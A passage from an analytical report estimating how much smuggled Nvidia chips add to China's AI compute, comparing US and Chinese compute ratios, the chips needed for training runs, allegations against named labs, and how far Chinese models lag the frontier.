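The table uses 14.4 million H100e for the United States and 1.1 million for China's legal and domestic chips. The last column adds ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented compute, 1.03 million, to China's total.

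| Smuggled H100e through 2025 | Chinese compute, H100e | US lead | US lead with rented chips added to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100,000 | 13 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 290,000 (low) | 1,390,000 | 10 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1,760,000 | 8 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 1,600,000 (high) | 2,700,000 | 5 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

At the median estimates, rental alone cuts the US lead from 13 to 6.8, while smuggling alone cuts it only to 8. Smuggling matters less once the count includes rented chips, because it adds to a larger Chinese total.

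These ratios leave the US total unchanged, which is correct for rented chips in Malaysia or Japan. If every rented chip were in the United States, moving them all from the US total to China's would lower the median ratio from 5.2 to 4.8.

Smuggling also moves compute between countries without adding to the world total, since Nvidia had already sold the chips. Most known cases involve buyers in Southeast Asia, but Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. If every smuggled chip had come out of the US total, the median ratio would be 7.8 instead of 8.2.

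Which total is used for China matters more. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers. With ChinaTalk's fuller count, the US lead is 10.5 to 1 without smuggling and 7.1 to 1 with Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate. This comparison slightly understates the US lead because the world total also leaves out small chipmakers outside China.

Many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A delay reduces the US total more than the Chinese one, because the US stock has grown faster and more of it is new. With a three-month delay in the United States and none in China, the median ratio would be 6.5 to 1. Chinese companies also need time to install chips, so the ratio for working chips is probably between 6.5 and 8 to 1.

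Other published estimates are similar:

- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a US advantage of 9 to 1.
- Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute.
- Epoch AI's import data imply about 7 to 1 (72% divided by 10%).

All three fall within the range that smuggling estimates alone would produce, so their differences are weak evidence about whose figure for the United States is better.

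### Smuggled chips compared with single US companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used by five US labs. The median estimate of China's smuggled compute was about equal to that used by the smallest of the five, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI).

| Lab | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Smuggled stock as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
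| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 42% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 55% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 66% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 107% |

These are estimates of the compute each lab uses, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, so adding their figures to Microsoft's or Amazon's holdings would count the same chips twice. The OpenAI figure is one of the firmer ones, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the DeepMind and Meta figures as especially uncertain, because outsiders can't see how much compute a parent company gives its AI lab.

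At the end of 2025, all the compute inside China, including the median estimate of smuggled chips, was about equal to what OpenAI used. Without the smuggled chips, China's total would have been slightly below Anthropic's. The United States led China 8 to 1 as a country, but no single US lab had eight times as much compute as China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while US companies keep theirs separate. Full pooling would have given China roughly as much compute as the largest US lab, and renting more would have put it ahead.

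Google owned about 5 million H100e, more than seven times the smuggled stock, and Meta owned 2.3 million. Google had more compute than Chinese companies owned, rented and smuggled combined, even at the upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute. But Google's AI lab used only about a third of the company's compute.

Smuggled chips also look modest beside the largest single data centres. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, compares more than 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. This is about right, since according to Epoch AI the largest data centre had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025 and the record has doubled every seven months since 2024, which would put it at about 600,000 in January 2026. By November, Colossus 2 had reached about 1.2 million H100e, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger. The chips smuggled over two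 years would have equalled just over half of that.

### How the gap changed in 2026

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

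Published figures imply different totals for the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth over a year at 2.6-fold, which gives about 31 million in mid-2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large data centres held about 12 million H100e in July, or 27% of the world's deployed compute, which implies a world total of 44 million. Some of those data centres are still under construction, so Liang's figures may mix planned and deployed capacity, and 31 million is more believable.

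A rough projection for the end of 2026 goes as follows:

1. The world stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, so chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. At 2.5 times that rate, they would sell about 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million.
2. If the United States gets 78% of the new compute, as it did in the first half of the year, it ends 2026 with about 40 million.
3. Huawei's expected output and the H200s that have reached the mainland add about 950,000 to China's 1.1 million, for about 2.05 million from legal and domestic sources.

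| | End of 2025 | End of 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|
| US lead without smuggled chips | 13 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| US lead if smuggling had stopped at 660,000 | 8 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| US lead with 310,000 to 625,000 more smuggled in 2026 | not applicable | 12 or 13 to 1 |

The projection depends heavily on growth in the United States. In May, Epoch AI expected the world stock to triple again in 2026, which would bring it to 60 million and raise every ratio in the last column. Releasing the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would lower the ratios.

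If China's stock of smuggled chips stops growing, it will soon be small compared with the US stock. According to Epoch AI, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom ships as much compute in a month as smugglers moved into China through 2025.

Smugglers would have had to bring about 2.2 million H100e into China during 2026 to hold the US lead at 8 to 1 through the end of that year. That is more than four times Epoch AI's median for 2025 and over three times the highest figure that the suspicious server trade supports. SemiAnalysis's estimate for all years implies roughly 2.1 million H100e, and even that total would leave a US lead of nearly 10 to 1.

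Still, smuggling could matter as much to China as before. Faster growth in US compute raises the ratio of US to Chinese compute with or without smuggled chips. The percentage by which smuggling lowers that ratio depends only on the share of China's compute that is smuggled. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the chips already smuggled would lower the ratio by about 24% at the end of 2026, compared with 37% a year earlier. If smugglers brought in another 625,000 H100e during 2026, the reduction would be 39%.

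### Two ways to read the same numbers

Smuggling has increased China's compute by half or more, and it has left the United States far ahead. Both statements are true of the same 660,000 H100e:

- It adds 60% to the compute that Chinese companies own in Epoch AI's data, or 48% to ChinaTalk's fuller count.
- It lowers the US lead by 37%, which is always the same as the smuggled share of the compute inside China.
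- It closes 5% of the difference between the two countries, which is about 13.3 million H100e without smuggling.

The compute that smuggling added in China measures how much it has weakened the export controls. This is the right figure for an official deciding how much to spend on enforcement, because it is the amount that perfect enforcement could have taken away. It does not depend on the US total. If US companies had bought twice as many chips, Chinese labs would still have had the same amount of extra compute.

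The ratio indicates how much more AI the United States can develop and run than China. Parrack argues that this matters more as AI improves, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, as well as more AI workers across the economy. On that view, a fall in the ratio from 13 to 8 is a real loss for the United States, though the country would keep a large advantage.

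The 5% figure shows only that smuggling could not have brought China level with the United States by the end of 2025. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that smuggling seemed unlikely to supply the "millions of chips" needed to significantly close the gap with the largest US companies. A few weeks later it estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute. Both findings can be true because China had so little compute to begin with.

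### The US lead under different export policies

Legal sales could narrow the gap more than smuggling has. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million H200s. Adding a million H100e to China's stock at the end of 2025, including the median estimate of smuggled chips, would reduce the US lead from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Adding the 100,000 H200s that may have reached the mainland would reduce the lead only from 8.2 to 1 to 7.7 to 1.

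Exports can also narrow the gap by reducing US compute. H200s compete with newer chips for memory, factory capacity and packaging, and IFP calculates that for each newly made H200, US customers lose B200 production equal to 1.7 times the H200's processing performance. But Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in stock in early 2026, and IFP found only weak evidence that selling those would take chips from US buyers.

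The same reasoning applies to smuggled chips while supply is short, since another customer can't buy a B200 that goes to China. If US companies would have bought every smuggled chip, the US lead without smuggling would have been 13.7 instead of 13.1.

Rhodium Group projects the US compute lead over China to 2030, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. It models two US policies. The "transactional" policy lets Chinese companies rent compute through large US cloud providers, while the strict policy shuts off smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

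| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The strict measures would double the US compute lead in 2027, but mostly by ending compute rental. Under IFP's forecast for the end of that year, China would lose 4.4 million H100-equivalents, of which smuggled chips and H200s together would account for at most 1.6 million.

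Supporters of chip sales, including Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. IFP counters that exports would do little to slow Chinese chipmakers, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing will probably protect Huawei's market whatever Washington sells.

By Rhodium Group's figures, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly under either policy, the United States' lead in 2030 would be more than three times as large under strict controls as under legal sales. If strict controls caused fast growth and legal sales prevented it, the lead would be 5 to 1 under both. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory makes slow growth more likely for the next two years, because more demand for its chips would not increase its memory supply.

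## What smuggled chips add to Chinese labs' frontier capability

The best Chinese model was about three months behind the best US model in early December 2026. A rough calculation suggests that the gap would be two or three months wider without smuggled chips. The effect is modest, even though these chips make up about a third of the compute inside China, because training one leading model takes only a small part of the smuggled stock. Chinese labs can also partly make up for missing chips by renting compute abroad and learning from US models. A lab that relies mainly on smuggled chips would lose much more without them.

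### Who holds the chips

No single lab can use all the chips counted in a national total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If one Chinese lab had held the whole smuggled stock at the end of 2025 (660,000 H100e by Epoch AI's median), it would have had as much compute as OpenAI had around May 2025. If ten labs had shared the stock equally, each would have had less than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

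No good figures exist for the real distribution. Epoch AI's estimates of compute by developer cover only US companies so far. AI labs did not get all the smuggled chips. Chinese universities bought some, and prosecutors allege that others went to a conglomerate with ties to the military.

In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. They doubted that this was enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the compute went to serving users, and large Ascend clusters ran far below their peak speed.

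### How many chips one training run needs

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100's contribution depends on its speed, how much of that speed the software can use, and how long the run lasts:

1. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion.
2. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one H100 delivers about 3 × 10²¹ operations.
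3. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,500 H100s, or 13,000 B200s.

That is about 5% of the median estimate of the smuggled stock, or 11% at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 2% at the high end. Training with 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of chips needed.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Until recently, that would have looked small for a leading model, but some of those models advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

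Vladimir Nesov notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The last two rows of the table are Nesov's guesses.

| Training run | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Share of median smuggled stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | about 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 0.5% |
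| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.0, possible size | 3 × 10²⁶ | 97,500 | 15% |
| Anthropic's next large model, possible size | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 488,000 | 74% |

McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a Chinese lab might need more compute than Anthropic to get the same result. But the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme alone would have been enough for four simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. The supply of smuggled chips would be a tight limit only for runs of the size in the last row, which would also require a lab to put most of the smuggled chips in China into one cluster.

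### Experiments and serving users

Final training runs explain little of the difference in compute between US and Chinese labs. Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would have occupied less than 3% of its chips for three months. The rest were available for training other models, testing new methods and serving customers.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical split of a leading lab's compute: 64% for research on making models more capable, 19% for serving customers, 7% idle, and the rest for safeguards and other research. By contrast, ChinaTalk estimates that inference accounts for about three-quarters of the chips China as a whole needs for training and inference. A country with many businesses using AI would naturally serve more users per researcher than one frontier lab does, but the difference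 may also mean that Chinese labs have little compute left for experiments.

Losing chips could therefore weaken a lab gradually. A lab with a third fewer chips can still complete its next training run, but it tests fewer ideas beforehand and may choose a worse design. It may also have to limit how many people use the finished model, which reduces the revenue that pays for the next one.

### What is known about named labs

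The most detailed allegations concern Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($65 million). The servers belong to Lingmeixin, which describes itself as a drone distributor and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents don't show how that company got them, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

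Moonshot disputes the documents. It says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. Nvidia said the firms involved are not its customers, and Supermicro said it does no business with them. Moonshot's name stopped appearing in the records after Bloomberg asked for comment.

Even if the documents are accurate, the deal covers only 256 chips, at eight per server. Those chips are equivalent to 640 H100s and could perform about 2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. The deal also came too late to help train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

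White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a separate accusation about K3 in July, saying that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Chips Moonshot used in Thailand would not count as smuggled, and Kratsios did not say where the acquired servers were.

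In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue examined the published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Before training starts, software fills a model with initial values that depend partly on the hardware. DePue recovered traces of these values and searched for the type of chip that would reproduce them.

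Six models the four companies had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. DePue confirmed the match for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on physical Blackwell chips. US officials and reporters had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwells, but had not published technical evidence.

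The fingerprint shows which chips created the initial weights, and a lab that created them on Blackwells probably trained on Blackwells too. But it can't show where the chips were, and the labs could have rented them legally in Southeast Asia. US officials also feared that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). The study is therefore good evidence that leading labs have moved to Blackwells, but weak evidence that they used smuggled ones.

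Alibaba's case shows how hard it can be to separate smuggled chips from rented ones. It rented chips in Southeast Asia from Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which Grunewald says makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Grunewald also cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that the US suspected smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to Alibaba through Thailand.

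The 32 B300s that Tom's Hardware reported in China Telecom's network would add only 80 H100e, even if they are inside China. Together, these reports link named labs to only a tiny part of the estimated smuggled stock. Unless the estimates are far too high, most of the chips must have unidentified owners or users.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Few leading Chinese models have been trained without Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. In January 2024, iFlytek's Spark 3.5 reportedly became the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. iFlytek followed it a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1.

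ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. That division seems to have lasted. By July 2026, Chinese chips made up more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the main exception. At the run's estimated pace, its 50,000 domestic chips would take about 11 months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

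### How far behind Chinese models are

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier on December 3, 2026, according to the most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The gap is the time since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score of 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

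The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so any figure for it needs a date. Moonshot had released the model in October, before it published the weights, so the true lag at release was a little shorter.

Other measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Moonshot leads among open-weight models, and the best US open-weight model was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's method, so these figures mostly measure the gap between China and the United States.

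| What the comparison covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index (Mozilla) | September 2026 | about 4 months on average |
| Cyberattack skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The two middle rows come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By its calculation, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. The last row comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which puts the cyber gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

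The gap can be much larger on particular skills, such as cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did better. In December, AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, in three simulated networks.

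These measurements may understate the US lead, because labs can keep stronger models private. Even so, a lag of three to seven months is short for a country with about an eighth of US compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate an eightfold increase takes 18 months. Something other than chips must be compensating for much of the compute gap.

### What could replace smuggled chips

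Chinese labs have several possible substitutes, and which ones work depends on the task.

H20s are the best substitute for smuggled chips in serving users. The H20s that China bought legally have about four times the total memory bandwidth of the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, and nearly three times that of the chips in Epoch AI's. They are poor substitutes for training, because it would take about 4.4 million H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of the smuggled chips, three times as many as China bought.

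Huawei's Ascend chips could do more of both jobs, but Huawei can't make enough of them. Replacing the smuggled chips would take about 860,000 Ascend 910Cs based on their rated performance, or 2.1 to 2.6 million based on the training performance estimated by Cunningham's model. Huawei expects to make about 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026. One training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 105,000 to 130,000 910Cs for 90 days, about as many as the Horinger data centre probably holds.

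For training, renting clusters abroad is the closest substitute for smuggled chips, because those clusters contain the same Nvidia chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. But a US rule of November 2026 restricts large rentals, and Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia the week the rule came out, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot has also looked for capacity in Europe, mainly for inference, though it asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

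Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Nesov estimates that new pretraining methods, available from 2026, cut this compute to about a third. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets scored on them, can also make the same pretrained model more capable. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

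Better algorithms help a lab trying to catch up more than one trying to lead. If a method cuts the compute needed to train last spring's best model by two-thirds, a Chinese lab can train that model sooner, but a US lab can use the same method on eight times as many chips. Labs also need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods. McCandlish calls compute an important foundation of AI research.

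Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, lets a lab benefit from the compute used to train that other model. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using an internal platform for "large scale distillation" of US models, including Anthropic's Fable, to build K3. If true, this would help explain how a lab with far fewer chips stays only a few months behind. Distillation works only while the lab has access to the stronger model, and it is unlikely to take the lab far past that model. The lab also still needs chips to train and run its own model.

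### The case that smuggling matters a great deal

Chinese labs prefer to train on Nvidia chips of H100 class or better, and about four-fifths of those in mainland China are smuggled. The H800s that China bought legally are now three years old. At least one major DeepSeek run on Ascend chips failed, and all four labs in DePue's study have moved to a generation of chips that the United States never let China buy.

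Prices support this view. Bloomberg estimated that the Qingyang rental cost about 4.5 times the US rate, so the money spent on its 32 servers could have rented about 144 in the United States. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if an H20 or an Ascend did the job nearly as well. But part of the price may compensate the owner for legal risk, and the estimate comes from a single deal that Moonshot disputes.

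The small number of chips needed for a training run can also make smuggling look more important. If 32,500 H100s are enough to train a leading model, one successful smuggling scheme can supply a lab with all the chips it needs to do so. Export controls that let through just 5% of the estimated stock would fail to prevent this.

### The case that smuggling matters little

But the same figure of 32,500 means that China has enough chips without smuggling. The H800s it bought legally could support three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once if their owners pooled them. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their best models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia, and Meituan trained a large model on Chinese-made chips.

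The capability gap has also narrowed while the US lead in compute has probably grown. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. If chips were the main limit, Chinese models should have fallen further behind. But smuggling grew over the same period, and the models might have lagged more without it.

### An estimate of the difference

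One way to weigh these arguments is to ask how long Chinese labs would take to make up for the lost compute:

delay in years = ln(compute with smuggling ÷ compute without it) ÷ ln(growth per year)

In IFP's forecast, China's accessible compute grows about 1.9-fold in a year. If algorithms also make each chip three times as useful, effective compute grows about 5.7-fold. The table uses Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate and the end-of-2025 totals.

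| Chips the lab can draw on | Share lost without smuggling | Delay from growth in chips alone | Delay with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accessible compute | 22% | 4.5 months | 1.7 months |
| All compute inside China | 33% | 7 months | 2.7 months |
| Only H100-class Nvidia chips inside China | 85% | 35 months | 13 months |

The last column is the better guide to capability. Most large labs can rent chips abroad and use H20s and Ascends, so the first two rows are closer to their position. Those rows give the estimate of two or three months, which ranges from under one month to about five across Epoch AI's interval for the smuggled stock.

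The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with fewer experiments, which makes the delay look too short. Leaving out distillation has the opposite effect, because a lab that learns from US models depends less on its own compute. The third row is an upper limit, since a lab in that position would switch to other chips instead of waiting a year.

Most of the evidence suggests that smuggled chips have had a small effect on the best Chinese models so far. They have probably had a larger effect on how many people can use those models and how many labs can compete. Smuggled chips could matter more in 2027. If the new US rule ends most rentals, labs will move from the first row of the table towards the second, and a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations would need more H100-class chips than China has ever bought legally.
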